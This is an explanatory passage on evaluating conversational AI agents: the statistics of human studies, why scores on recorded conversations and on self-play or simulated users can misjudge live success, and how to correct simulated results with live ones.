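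Human evaluations have often used small samples. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers presented at a 2019 language-technology conference, in which people rated the output of different systems. In 69% of the comparisons, they rated 100 items or fewer. The most common design had three raters per item. Card and colleagues simulated this design with 100 items. When raters and items varied as much as they did in most of the datasets examined, the design had less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than a fifth of the rating scale. Over a third of the comparisons did not state how many ratings each item received.

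### One-tailed tests, several comparisons and early stopping

A *one-tailed*, or one-sided, test halves the p-value when the difference is in the predicted direction. Fried and colleagues used one for the 2021 OneCommon agent. This did not affect their main result, because the two-sided p-value would have been below 0.001 if the games were split evenly between the three kinds of partner. It probably did matter when they limited the comparison to more skilled workers. With a two-sided test, the difference would presumably have stopped being significant before the 68th percentile of skill.

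A one-tailed test is reasonable when researchers commit to it in advance and would keep the old agent whether the new one is worse or merely no better. It needs about a fifth fewer conversations than a two-tailed test. If researchers choose the direction after seeing the results, their chance of a false positive doubles from 5% to 10%.

Making several comparisons raises a similar problem. The 2023 OneCommon study had three kinds of partner, which allows three comparisons. *Holm's method* corrects for this by first comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, and continuing to the next p-value only if the first is below that threshold. The smallest p-value here is 0.045, which is above the threshold of 0.017, so no difference would be significant. If the researchers had chosen SPC against the 2021 agent as the main comparison beforehand, they could have tested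 it at 0.05 without correction.

Testing whether gaps between systems are statistically significant matters more when a study ranks more systems. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such analyses, re-examines a published comparison of many models. A third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

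Researchers who want the option of stopping early can plan for it by using stricter thresholds. For five evenly spaced checks, *Pocock's rule* requires a p-value below about 0.016 each time. The *O'Brien–Fleming rule* starts with a threshold of about 0.00001 and relaxes it to 0.041 by the last check, so a study that runs to the end loses little power. Either rule limits false positives to 5% overall. However, a study that stops early will tend to overestimate the gain, because it is most likely to stop when chance has favored the new agent.

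### How to report a gain

Many AI evaluations include no measure of uncertainty. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, only 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks ran any statistical test, and when leading developers include error bars, they usually show one standard error.

Error bars of one standard error make a difference look more certain than it is. They would run from 64.0% to 73.5% for SPC and from 51.0% to 60.1% for the 2021 agent, with a clear space between them. The 95% intervals, from 59.5% to 78.0% and from 46.6% to 64.6%, overlap. This overlap does not mean the difference is insignificant, since the interval for the difference itself just excludes zero. It is therefore best to show the interval for the difference as well as the interval for each agent.

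Readers also need to know which sources of variation an interval covers. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference's checklist, reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), asks authors to name these sources, along with their method and assumptions. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists sampling methods, hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure among the things that can change a score.

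The choice of participants is often the largest source of uncertainty that a live study's interval leaves out. The OneCommon intervals account for chance variation within one set of games, but not for the difference that another group of workers could make. The success rate of human pairs rose by 22.6 points between the 2021 and 2023 studies. Chance would rarely produce such a large change, even if only a third of the 2021 games were between people. An interval of 13 points either way can therefore still be too narrow to predict what another research group will find.

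A good report includes the counts for both systems, the absolute gain and its interval, and the number of people and tasks. It can add the relative gain if both success rates appear beside it. It should also specify the test, whether it was one-sided or two-sided, how many comparisons the researchers made, and when they decided to stop. Card and colleagues also recommend publishing anonymised raw data, which would let others account for clustering if the original analysis did not.

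The central result of the 2023 OneCommon study could read: "People succeeded in 66 of 96 games with SPC (68.8%) and 65 of 117 with the 2021 agent (55.6%), a gain of 13.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 26.1; two-sided p about 0.05). The relative gain was 24% (0% to 53%). Nineteen people played on 100 boards, and these intervals assume that every game is independent."

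## Why can scores on recorded human conversations fail to predict live success?

A reliable live comparison takes hundreds of conversations, so developers usually rely on tests that are easier to run while an agent is still changing. One of the easiest is corpus evaluation, but its scores can be misleading, as a short invented conversation shows.

Suppose a customer in a recorded chat asks a bicycle shop to move a repair appointment. The clerk asks whether she means the one on Tuesday. She says yes and asks for Thursday instead. The clerk offers 10 o'clock or 3 o'clock, she picks "the later one", and the clerk confirms Thursday at 3. In a corpus evaluation, the agent writes each of the clerk's three replies, given the recorded chat up to that point.

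### Mistakes without consequences

Suppose the agent's first reply wrongly tells the customer that she has no booking. A live customer would protest, look for her order number or leave. The recorded customer says yes and asks for Thursday, because she was answering the human clerk's question. The software then replaces the agent's mistake with that question, so the agent starts its second turn with an error-free history. The agent can get two of three replies right, even though a live conversation might have ended after the first.

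Errors also add up. An agent that gets each reply right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. But a live customer can correct the agent, and a good agent will recover. A corpus score doesn't measure how errors build up over a conversation or whether the agent recovers from them.

Putting the agent's own replies into the history doesn't fully solve this, because the customer's recorded lines may no longer fit them. For example, if the agent offers 3 o'clock or 5 o'clock, the customer's recorded reply "the later one" means 5, so the agent would be wrong to confirm 3 as the clerk did.

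In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested four programs, all now obsolete, that answer questions about a passage the questioner can't see. When they replaced the recorded answers in 100 conversations with the best program's own, 23% of the questions became invalid, most often because a word such as "it" no longer referred to the right thing. In over a third of those cases, the program had given an acceptable answer that differed from the recorded one.

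They also collected 1,446 live conversations on Mechanical Turk and had other workers check the answers against the passage. F1 here measures word overlap with the recorded answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Program | F1, recorded answers in the history | F1, program's own answers in the history | Correct answers in live conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 82.6% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 81.0% |
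| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 87.8% |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 87.9% |

GraphFlow beat BERT in the usual corpus test but came last in the live test with people. It trailed BERT by only 1.6 points there, which could be chance. Its 15-point drop in the third column is clearer evidence of a weakness, since the other programs dropped by between six and nine points. Using each program's own answers also ranked all four in the same order as the live test, even though some of the questions no longer made sense.

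### Matching the words instead of judging the outcome

The clerk in the bicycle shop asked, "Is that the one on Tuesday?" An agent that asks "Which booking would you like to move?" is just as helpful but shares few words with the clerk, so it would score lower on word overlap than an agent that gets the day wrong and asks "Is that the one on Friday?"

Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, built 16 booking agents from interchangeable components and tested them on 1,000 MultiWOZ tasks with a simulated user. Two of the agents differed only in the component that words the replies. One component wrote new sentences and scored 51.6 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human replies. The other reused sentences from the corpus and scored 33.1. The agent with the higher-scoring component succeeded in only 43.0% of tasks, while the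 other succeeded in 80.9%. Takanobu and colleagues suggest that leaving out or adding a detail does more harm than unusual wording.

Another common corpus score is the average log probability that the agent's model gives to the clerk's actual words:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid \text{everything recorded before } w_i)$$

This average gives every word the same weight. Suppose the clerk's final message has 20 words, and only the "3" affects whether the customer arrives at the right time. Agent A gives the "3" a probability of 0.9 and each other word 0.5. Agent B gives the "3" a probability of 0.1 and each other word 0.6. B has the better average (−0.60 versus −0.66). But if the agents choose words with these probabilities, A gives the right time in 90% of conversations and B in 10%.

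### People in recordings and people in live tests

Customers may write differently to a program than to a clerk. The bicycle shop's customer might type only "reschedule thurs", just as people in OneCommon and CerealBar sent shorter messages to agents than to each other. An agent can score well on recorded conversations between customers and the clerk and still misread a message like hers.

Li and colleagues saw such a change in the questions people asked. Live participants asked the programs more open questions, and more questions the passage couldn't answer, than people had asked the human answerers in the recordings. One reason was that the programs' mistakes disrupted the conversation. Another was that the programs could not indicate which topics were worth pursuing, as the human answerers had.

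The mix of questions affected the ranking. When people asked questions that the passage could answer, GraphFlow was right 83.2% of the time and BERT 75.9%. GraphFlow fell behind overall because it did worse on unanswerable questions, and recorded conversations with few such questions would hide that weakness.

The recorded people may also be unusually successful. If the bicycle shop saves only the conversations that ended in an appointment, its corpus leaves out everyone who gave up or couldn't explain what they wanted. Researchers often select in a similar way when they build a corpus. For OneCommon, they coached the players, and the corpus test used only successful games. An agent tested on such recordings always has a clear and patient partner.

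### Better scores and worse agents

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team encountered several of these problems with its virtual-house agents. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes MIA, an agent the team trained to imitate people using almost three years' worth of recorded play. Players were idle for about 69% of the recorded time on average. A model can therefore raise its average log probability by predicting when a player does nothing, while the moment when the player grasps the right object hardly affects the score.

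Some changes to MIA's design improved its log probability but made its behaviour worse. Developers often stop training when the error on recordings set aside for testing is lowest, to keep a model from memorizing its training data. Every agent the team stopped at this point did worse with people than the same agent trained for longer. Larger models also did clearly better with people than smaller ones, although their error on the test recordings was about the same.

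People judged MIA successful in just over 70% of live interactions. The paper's abstract says MIA succeeds "75% of the time", but according to the main text, 75% is MIA's success rate divided by the rate for human players in the same role.

In 2022, the team compared live evaluation with three cheaper tests across a range of agents. One was a set of scripted tasks, in which software gives a fixed instruction and checks the result. Another was the team's Standardised Test Suite, in which an agent takes over partway through a recording. The intervals below are rough and assume 19 agents, a number that fits the published p-values.

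| Cheaper test | Rank correlation with live results | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of recorded actions | 0.46 | 0.01 to 0.76 |
| Scripted tasks | 0.64 | 0.26 to 0.85 |
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 | 0.56 to 0.92 |

According to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, log probability was informative mainly for poor agents, because many of the good ones had nearly the same score. Scripted tasks check an outcome, but someone has to program what counts as success. A check for whether an agent has lifted an object needs an exact height, and one written to accept "blue" may reject "cyan". In the 2021 study, correcting the check for counting tasks changed scores by up to 30%.

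The live scores are also an imperfect standard. People gave weaker agents easier instructions, so a test with equally hard instructions for every agent could produce a different ranking for that reason alone. With about 2,200 episodes per agent, chance would move a live success rate by only about two points either way if the episodes were independent.

Takanobu and colleagues found an even more direct conflict between component scores and performance in whole conversations. They compared *state trackers*, which record what the customer wants, such as a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre. They scored each tracker on the corpus by the share of turns at which its whole record was correct.

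| State tracker | Whole record correct (corpus) | Success of the full agent (simulated user) |
|---|---|---|
| SUMBT | 46.7% | 27.8% |
| TRADE | 48.6% | 22.4% |
| COMER | 48.8% | 17.3% |

The three trackers rank in opposite orders on the two measures. TRADE also had a lower success rate than SUMBT (30.8% versus 40.4%) when the researchers combined each with a different reply component. Takanobu and colleagues think errors in the corpus labels may explain the conflict. They also point out that the corpus test uses the correct history, while mistakes in a full conversation carry over from turn to turn. In one example, an agent missed the price range, and the simulated customer then asked for the postcode repeatedly.

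The study couldn't confirm this reversal with live partners because its human evaluation didn't include an agent with TRADE. In that evaluation, 100 Mechanical Turk workers talked to each of five agents and judged whether they had succeeded. The agent that did best with the simulated user also did best with people, but its success rate fell from 80.9% to 62%. The SUMBT agent's rate barely changed, from 27.8% to 27%. Two other agents fell from about 48% to 23%, and the fifth fell from 40.4% to 14%.

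Takanobu and colleagues also report a correlation between simulated and human results for each agent, ranging from 0.46 to 0.72. Each correlation covers only one agent, so these figures do not show how well the simulated user ranked the agents. The SUMBT agent ranked last of the five with the simulated user but second with people, though its lead with people over the two agents at 23% could easily be due to chance.

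### Replaying the start and judging the outcome

DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite uses recordings only to set up a situation. The team chose 160 scenarios, ten in each of 16 categories, from recordings it had not used for training. In one scenario, a player asks someone to touch a particular candle with a pillow, and the agent takes over after the instruction. Each agent attempts every scenario ten times.

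One agent picked up a candle and touched a cushion with it, so it had evidently understood only parts of the instruction. Judging videos is much faster than live evaluation because annotators can skip through them and don't have to think of instructions.

Unlike log probability, this design lets an agent succeed in a different way from the recorded player, and lets a mistake after the takeover affect the rest of the attempt. But the history before the takeover still comes from two people, and the partner does nothing afterwards. The team considered having another trained agent play the partner, which would turn the test into a simulated-user evaluation.

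Annotators also make mistakes. They were right close to 90% of the time on a set of reference videos. Ordinary human players scored only about 73% on the suite, while experts scored close to 100%. In a sample of 100 human attempts marked as failures, 41 were marked that way because the annotator made a mistake, was too strict or faced an ambiguous case. An agent that scores 73% therefore still performs well below a careful person.

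The team suggests that researchers could choose scenarios that make the suite agree more closely with live results. They would then need to check the agreement on new agents, since scenarios chosen to fit one set of agents will partly reflect chance in those agents' results. This check is not always possible, as with the team's best agent, which was too slow to run in real time and so had a score on the suite but no live result.

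### Fixed tests of current models

Two studies from 2026 show that the problem persists with newer models, although neither compares a fixed test with live task success on a large scale. *InteractiveWorld* tests assistants that see through a person's smart glasses and talk them through household tasks in a simulated building. The main results use Gemini 3.1 Pro as a simulated user. *InteractiveWorld* also tests eight models on a static version of all 120 tasks, in which the assistant sees the recorded images up to the point where it has to respond, then answers a single question. The table averages the published scores of the eight models.

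| Kind of task | Static version | Interactive version |
|---|---|---|
| Making a decision | 65.0% | 60.6% |
| Finding an object | 46.9% | 26.3% |
| Helping a blind user | 52.5% | 31.3% |
| Planning | 48.1% | 18.8% |
| Step-by-step guidance | 43.8% | 12.5% |
| Preventing a mistake | 67.5% | 28.1% |

Every model scored 11 to 31 points higher overall on the static version. Much of the gap arises because, in a guidance task, the static version only requires the assistant to give the next useful instruction, while the interactive version requires the person to finish the job. An assistant that gives the right instruction 80% of the time would finish only 41% of tasks that need four right instructions. The gap is small for decisions, which often depend on one judgment.

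The large gap for preventing mistakes probably has another cause. In one task, a person is about to put unscored dough in the oven. In the static version, the assistant is asked whether it should interrupt, which reveals that something may be wrong. In the interactive version, it has to notice the problem and speak up unprompted.

The static scores still ranked the models fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.78 with the interactive scores. The clearest reversal was between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini led by 52% to 39% on the static version, but Opus led by 28% to 21% in interaction. In a smaller check, three people replaced the simulated person on 36 tasks, working with four of the assistants. Of these four, Claude Fable 5.1 did best and Gemini did worst in both this check and the static test. The check did not include Opus 4.8, so the reversal has not been tested with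 real people.

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether raising language models' scores on theory-of-mind tests leads them to give better help. *Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or feels. Researchers usually test it in language models with questions about short stories. As with a recorded conversation, nothing the model writes changes what happens in the story. Gong and colleagues applied four methods for improving these scores to two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

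One training method raised Llama's accuracy on a set of story questions from 60.5% to 80.6%. But when a simulated user worked with Llama on the ChatBench exam questions, accuracy was 70.8% with the training and 71.4% without it. None of the four training methods tested produced a statistically significant gain when simulated users worked with Llama on these questions, coding or document editing.

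The live part of the study covered only emotional support. One hundred people each chose a problem, such as poor sleep, and ranked replies from four or five versions of a model over three rounds. They showed no significant preference for any version. Each conversation continued from the highest-ranked reply, so it usually mixed replies from several versions. Gong and colleagues did not test the goal-oriented tasks with people because they considered simulation reliable enough for those tasks.

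### When a corpus score is good enough

Corpus scores have advantages. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) describes fixed tests as a common baseline, though generally a less accurate picture of performance. Once the recordings exist, these tests cost little, give every agent exactly the same input, and help developers find the cause of a failure. The bicycle shop's developers can stop the recording at "the later one" and check a hundred times whether the agent understands it as 3 o'clock. A live test might show that customers often arrive at the wrong time, but the cause would be harder to find because no two conversations would be the same.

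Scores on recorded conversations often rank systems correctly. Corpus and live rankings agreed for the OneCommon agents, and in ChatBench, GPT-4o stayed ahead of the smaller Llama model when people used them, although its lead shrank. In the study by Li and colleagues, ExCorD came first on both measures but was practically tied with HAM in the live test.

Scores on recorded conversations are most likely to rank agents correctly when the gap in scores is large and the agents are similar. DeepMind's results show that the kind of change made to an agent also matters. Training MIA on more data reduced its error on the test recordings and improved its live results, but error on the recordings did not predict the benefit of a larger model.

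It also helps to measure something that determines whether the conversation succeeds. Takanobu and colleagues compared two reply components, HDSA and LaRL. HDSA had the higher BLEU score (23.6 compared with 12.8), but LaRL scored higher on a corpus measure of whether replies supplied the requested information (79.2% compared with 68.9%). In full conversations with a simulated user, the LaRL agent succeeded 47.7% of the time and the HDSA agent 34.3%, the same ranking as on the information measure.

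Scores on recorded conversations are more reliable for short tasks than for long ones, because an early error has fewer later turns to affect. Recordings are also more useful if the people in them resemble the agent's users and include some who failed at the task. They are a poor way to evaluate an agent that asks many more questions than the recorded clerks did, even if customers would welcome the questions.

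Developers who have live results can check how well their corpus score predicts them. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) recommends this for conversational assistants, with engagement rather than task success as the outcome. In its method, developers finalize the scoring formula and record the predictions before users see the new version, so nobody can adjust the score to fit the result.

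It takes many comparisons to show convincingly that a corpus score predicts live success. If the agent with the higher corpus score did better in eight out of ten past live tests, the 95% Wilson interval for the score's accuracy runs from 49% to 94%, so the score might be no better than chance. The past tests should also include some agents with low corpus scores, to show whether the score leads developers to reject good ones.

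## Can another program stand in for the human partner?

A program playing the customer can respond when the agent says something new, unlike a customer in a recorded conversation. The program may be a copy of the agent or a separate simulated user, and either is cheap enough to run after every change to the agent. Whether the results hold for people depends on how the program differs from them and on what the developers want to know.

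### Why copies understand each other too well

Agents trained by playing against copies of themselves have beaten human experts at several competitive games. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why this training works less well for cooperation. In a competitive game, an agent that expects perfect play from its opponent can only gain from a human mistake. In their example, it expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, the agent counts on its partner to make the best choice, so it can lose points if the person chooses differently. In that example, it expects 8 points and gets 1.

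Copies that train together can also develop private signals. Agents playing the cooperative card game Hanabi learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. A human partner would not immediately understand this signal, and self-play would not reveal the problem because a copy already understands it.

Carroll and colleagues tested their argument in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, where two cooks deliver as many soups as they can without talking. In a kitchen with two pots, agents trained with copies of themselves (self-play) used only one pot and would wait there for soup while a human partner was filling the other. The researchers trained another agent with a program that imitated recorded human players. Sixty people each played with one agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation program scored higher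 than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two.

The agent's advantage over the self-play agents was smaller with people than with a program imitating people. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the program could not do. Testing with the simulated partner therefore identified the better agent but overstated its advantage.

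Language agents learn mostly from human writing, so they are less likely to invent a private code. But copies of the same agent still describe things in the same way and notice the same details. In OneCommon, success rates were 8 to 20 points higher in self-play than with people. Udagawa and Aizawa (2021), in *Maintaining Common Ground in Dynamic Environments*, made OneCommon's dots move and had players pick a shared dot up to five times in a row. The score is the average number of successful picks before the first mismatch.

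| Version of the agent | With a copy | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 1.94 | 1.00 |
| Cannot see where the dots are | 1.68 | 0.81 |
| Cannot see the dots move | 2.02 | 0.79 |

The version that could not see movement did best with a copy of itself and worst with people. This makes sense because about a third of the messages between human players described how a dot moved. Two copies can succeed without mentioning movement, but an agent that can't see it will misunderstand many human messages. The reversal could still be due to chance. With people, the full version succeeded on 44.5% of first picks and the version blind to movement on 37.0%, and even 200 games each would not be enough to establish that difference. The drop from self-play to play with people is much clearer, since every version lost about half its score or more.

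### Which half of the pair improved?

A well-known case against self-play comes from GuessWhich, the game in which a person questions an agent about a secret picture. In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) tested two versions of the answering agent, both long superseded. One had learned only to imitate human answers. The other had started the same way, then practised with a questioning program using reinforcement learning. In earlier tests with about 10,000 pictures, this practice had improved the secret picture's average rank among the questioning program's guesses from about 1,000th to about 500th.

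In the live test, 56 people each played ten games with one of the two versions. After reading a short description of the picture and asking nine questions, players needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the agent trained by imitation and 7.19 with the one trained by reinforcement learning (p = 0.44). Players also rated the two about equally for accuracy, fluency and four other qualities. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that improvement when agents play with each other does not seem to predict improvement when they play with people.

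Their own results suggest a narrower conclusion. They also tested each answering agent with two questioning programs, one from before the practice and one from after. The table shows the average number of guesses, so lower is better.

| Questioner | Imitating answerer | Reinforcement-trained answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Program before practice | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Program after practice | 4.7 | 4.7 |

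When both programs practiced, the average number of guesses fell from 5.6 to 4.7. Replacing only the questioner with its trained version produced the same reduction. Replacing only the answerer reduced the number by 0.3 with the untrained questioner and made no difference with the trained one. Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention that the choice of answerer hardly mattered in machine pairs, but they don't connect this to their main finding. The live test kept the answerer and replaced the questioner with a person, which removed the program that had improved more.

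The live test was also too small to detect the answerer's share of the gain. If the games were independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 fewer guesses with the reinforcement-trained agent to 1.1 more. That range includes an improvement of 0.3 guesses, the size seen with the untrained program. In a fairer test of whether the gain carries over, people would answer questions from both versions of the questioner. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest this as future work.

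### Simulated customers compared with 451 people

A separate simulated user avoids the problem of two identical partners, but it can still differ from a person. Zhou and colleagues measured these differences on τ-bench. Their 451 participants formed three separate groups, and each group covered all 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. Thirty-one language models then played the customer on those tasks, three times each. Eighteen of the models were proprietary, nine had open weights, and the other four had been trained specifically to imitate users or sound human.

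The agent's success rate was 63.6% with people and higher with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. It was lower with all four specialized models. Zhou and colleagues think these small models had trouble following the task instructions, so greater realism probably doesn't explain the lower rates. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

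The simulated customers also wrote differently from people. The table shows the share of the customer's messages with each feature.

| Feature | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite words, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Signs of uncertainty, such as "maybe" | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach, such as "instead" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

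Simulators also tended to give names, postcodes and order numbers before the agent asked for them. In one task, the agent looked up the wrong flight booking. The human participant just repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologized, said it wasn't sure which booking it meant, and told the agent to add three bags to the one it had found.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. This is plausible, since an agent has less to work out when the customer volunteers everything. But the study did not vary one behaviour at a time, so it can't show how much each contributed to the higher success rates. Human participants may also have misread their instructions more often than the simulators did. Their chat window also showed some of the agent's reasoning and tool use, which some found wordy.

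The models did no better at judging the conversations. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, it scored the agent higher than they did, by 55% of the scale for how human it seemed and by 18% for overall performance. It was slightly stricter than they were about whether the task had succeeded.

### A score for realism

Zhou and colleagues combine these comparisons in a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores:

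$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

The four *D* scores cover style, the amount of information given, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each averages several features, such as the share of polite messages. For a feature with value *M* for the model and *H* for people, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o's politeness scores 48, at 49.0% compared with 15.3%. *Eval* measures agreement with people's survey answers. *ECE* is the difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, using a calculation similar to that of Seshadri and colleagues. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared one group of participants with another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

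The index weakly reflects whether a simulator gives the right success rate, because ECE is only one of its six equally weighted parts. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a higher index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 62.1 compared with 60.3, because it wrote more like a person. But its ECE was 0.339, so its success rates were typically wrong by about 34 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ECE was 0.081, the same as the ECE between groups of people. Across all 31 simulators, the rank correlation between the index and accuracy on success rates is only about 0.23, even though the index includes that accuracy.

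Some of the behaviour scores are also crude. The software counts a word such as "instead" as a reaction to an error even if the agent made no mistake. Since the features are averages over many conversations, a simulator can match them without responding sensibly in any one conversation.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users to test whether existing measures of simulator quality would detect them. The simulated users worked with agents on apps, designs and documents. Some approved broken work, for example, and others pursued a different goal. An adapted version of the User-Sim Index detected none of the faults, and three other sets of measures detected five or six each. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but they were designed after the researchers saw what the existing ones missed. The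 index might also do better on the customer-service tasks its developers built it for.

More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except within the GPT family. Telling a model how people behave did not solve the problem either. For 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on these tasks. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer instead of more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Only one prompt was tested on one model, so a better prompt might work, but it would need testing against human conversations.

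### Simulators built from real conversations

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) got better results in *SimulatorArena* by basing each simulated user on a particular person. They collected 909 conversations between 107 Mechanical Turk workers and nine assistants, about half on mathematics problems and half on writing documents. GPT-4o then played the user. When given only the problem or topic and an instruction to reason before each message, it wrote about 90 words per message in the mathematics conversations, while people wrote about 16.

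The researchers next extracted a profile of the user from each real conversation. The profile could include what the person understood, what they wanted in the document, and how they wrote and gave feedback. With the best kind of profile, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5.33 to $6.50 for a human one.

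These correlations are encouraging, but they cover ratings of the interaction, not success rates. For each task, they compare 27 groups of conversations, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty or document type, not 27 different assistants. In the writing task, people gave similar ratings to every assistant except two weak ones, which probably made the ranking easier. Each profile also came from the conversation the simulator was trying to reproduce, so it may have contained information about how that conversation went. A stricter test would use profiles from conversations with some assistants to predict ratings of others.

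Profiles may have helped here, when the general instructions in the τ-bench study did not, because a profile describes one person's habits, whereas every simulated customer in that study got the same instructions to be hesitant, impatient and vague. More detail wasn't always better. For mathematics, a profile of how the person interacted worked better than the full profile, and simulators followed fewer style instructions when they were given more of them.

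A simulated user should also react to an agent unlike any it has seen. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a test of this with more than 4,000 conversations about buying clothes. Software randomly sent shoppers to a helpful assistant or to one the researchers had made confusing and bad at searching. The researchers then gave simulators examples only from conversations with the helpful assistant and tested the simulators with the bad one.

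A simulator given only written instructions stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. Two others, one trained on human conversations and one that looked up similar examples during the conversation, expressed more frustration and rejected more suggestions, as people had. A program trained to spot simulated conversations still recognized nearly all of them, partly by their flawless grammar. The change in reaction matters more than the grammar for comparing agents, because a simulated customer that responds equally well to every agent can't show which is better. However, the test used two very different assistants, so it does not show that these simulators could distinguish two good ones.

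Direct comparisons of simulated and human users are still scarce, according to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which compared the behaviour of the two.

### The same rate, the same ranking or the same failures

Whether a simulated user is good enough depends on the decision. A shop that wants to know how many customers will still need a human clerk has to get the success rate right. A developer choosing between two agents only needs to know which is better, and one who is fixing an agent needs to see the mistakes that customers will encounter. A simulator can be good for one of these purposes and bad for another, as in this invented example:

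| Customers | Agent A's success rate | Agent B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 52% |
| Simulator X | 78% | 70% |
| Simulator Y | 58% | 61% |

Simulator X's success rates are off by 18 points for both agents, but it ranks the agents correctly. Simulator Y's rates are closer to the human rates, but it ranks the worse agent higher. Even if a simulator matched agent A's 60% rate with people exactly, the agent could fail at different tasks with the simulator than with people. If the two sets of results were unrelated, they would agree on only 52% of tasks.

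In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) measure some of these differences separately. They compare overall success rates, then check whether a simulated and a human conversation on the same task had the same outcome. If both failed, they check whether the agent, the user or the environment was responsible, and what kind of mistake the agent made.

Success rates on τ-bench depend heavily on which model plays the customer, so results from a single unchecked simulator may be misleading. Seshadri and colleagues also found that changing the simulator moved the success rate by nearly nine points. Even when several simulators agree, they may all share an error, such as excessive politeness.

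Ranking is a less demanding standard, because an error that affects every agent equally cancels out. Zhou and colleagues could not test simulated rankings against people's, since their participants met only one agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators' rankings of nine agents with a ranking based on about 1,000 real sessions per agent. The best simulator, which used the SimulatorArena method, had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with the real ranking, which means it ordered about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like the real users but ordered only about 26 pairs correctly. The simulated and real rankings both used satisfaction, which a language model inferred from users' reactions, so the result may not hold for task success. In the older booking study by Takanobu and colleagues, the simulated user identified the best agent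 but ranked last the agent that came second with people.

Rankings go wrong when a simulator responds to agents differently than people would. In one example from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, a user wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent produced the image files, while another only wrote instructions for generating them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect", which hid the difference between the agents.

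Simulated users can also do part of the agent's work. A real user complained that a program was "just like not updating". Given the same project, the simulated user identified a programming error and told the agent which lines to change. Such help would make an agent that can't find its own errors look competent. This simulator wrote messages containing code about 3.5 times as often as real users did.

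A simulated user can expose some of an agent's mistakes without behaving like a typical customer. Cancelling the wrong order after a clear request, for example, is a fault whoever made the request. *SAGE* (Shea, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gave simulated customers information about a business's products and usual clientele, and found up to 33% more agent errors than with other simulators. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) also measures how many different tools a simulated user gets the agent to use, since errors in using a tool can appear only if the agent tries it. But the number of faults found this way does not show how often customers will encounter them, and a simulator that never gets impatient may miss faults that appear only with impatient users.

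### Correcting simulated results with live conversations

Developers don't have to choose between many cheap conversations and a few realistic ones. They can run a large set of tasks with a simulated user, run a smaller random set with both the simulated user and people, and use the smaller set to estimate the simulator's error. If *s* is the result with the simulated user and *h* the result with a person, each 1 for success and 0 for failure, the corrected success rate is

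$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-s_j)$$

Suppose an agent succeeds in 76% of 1,000 simulated conversations. On another 100 tasks, chosen at random from the same pool, the results are:

| | Succeeded with the simulated user | Failed with the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded with a person | 58 | 4 |
| Failed with a person | 16 | 22 |

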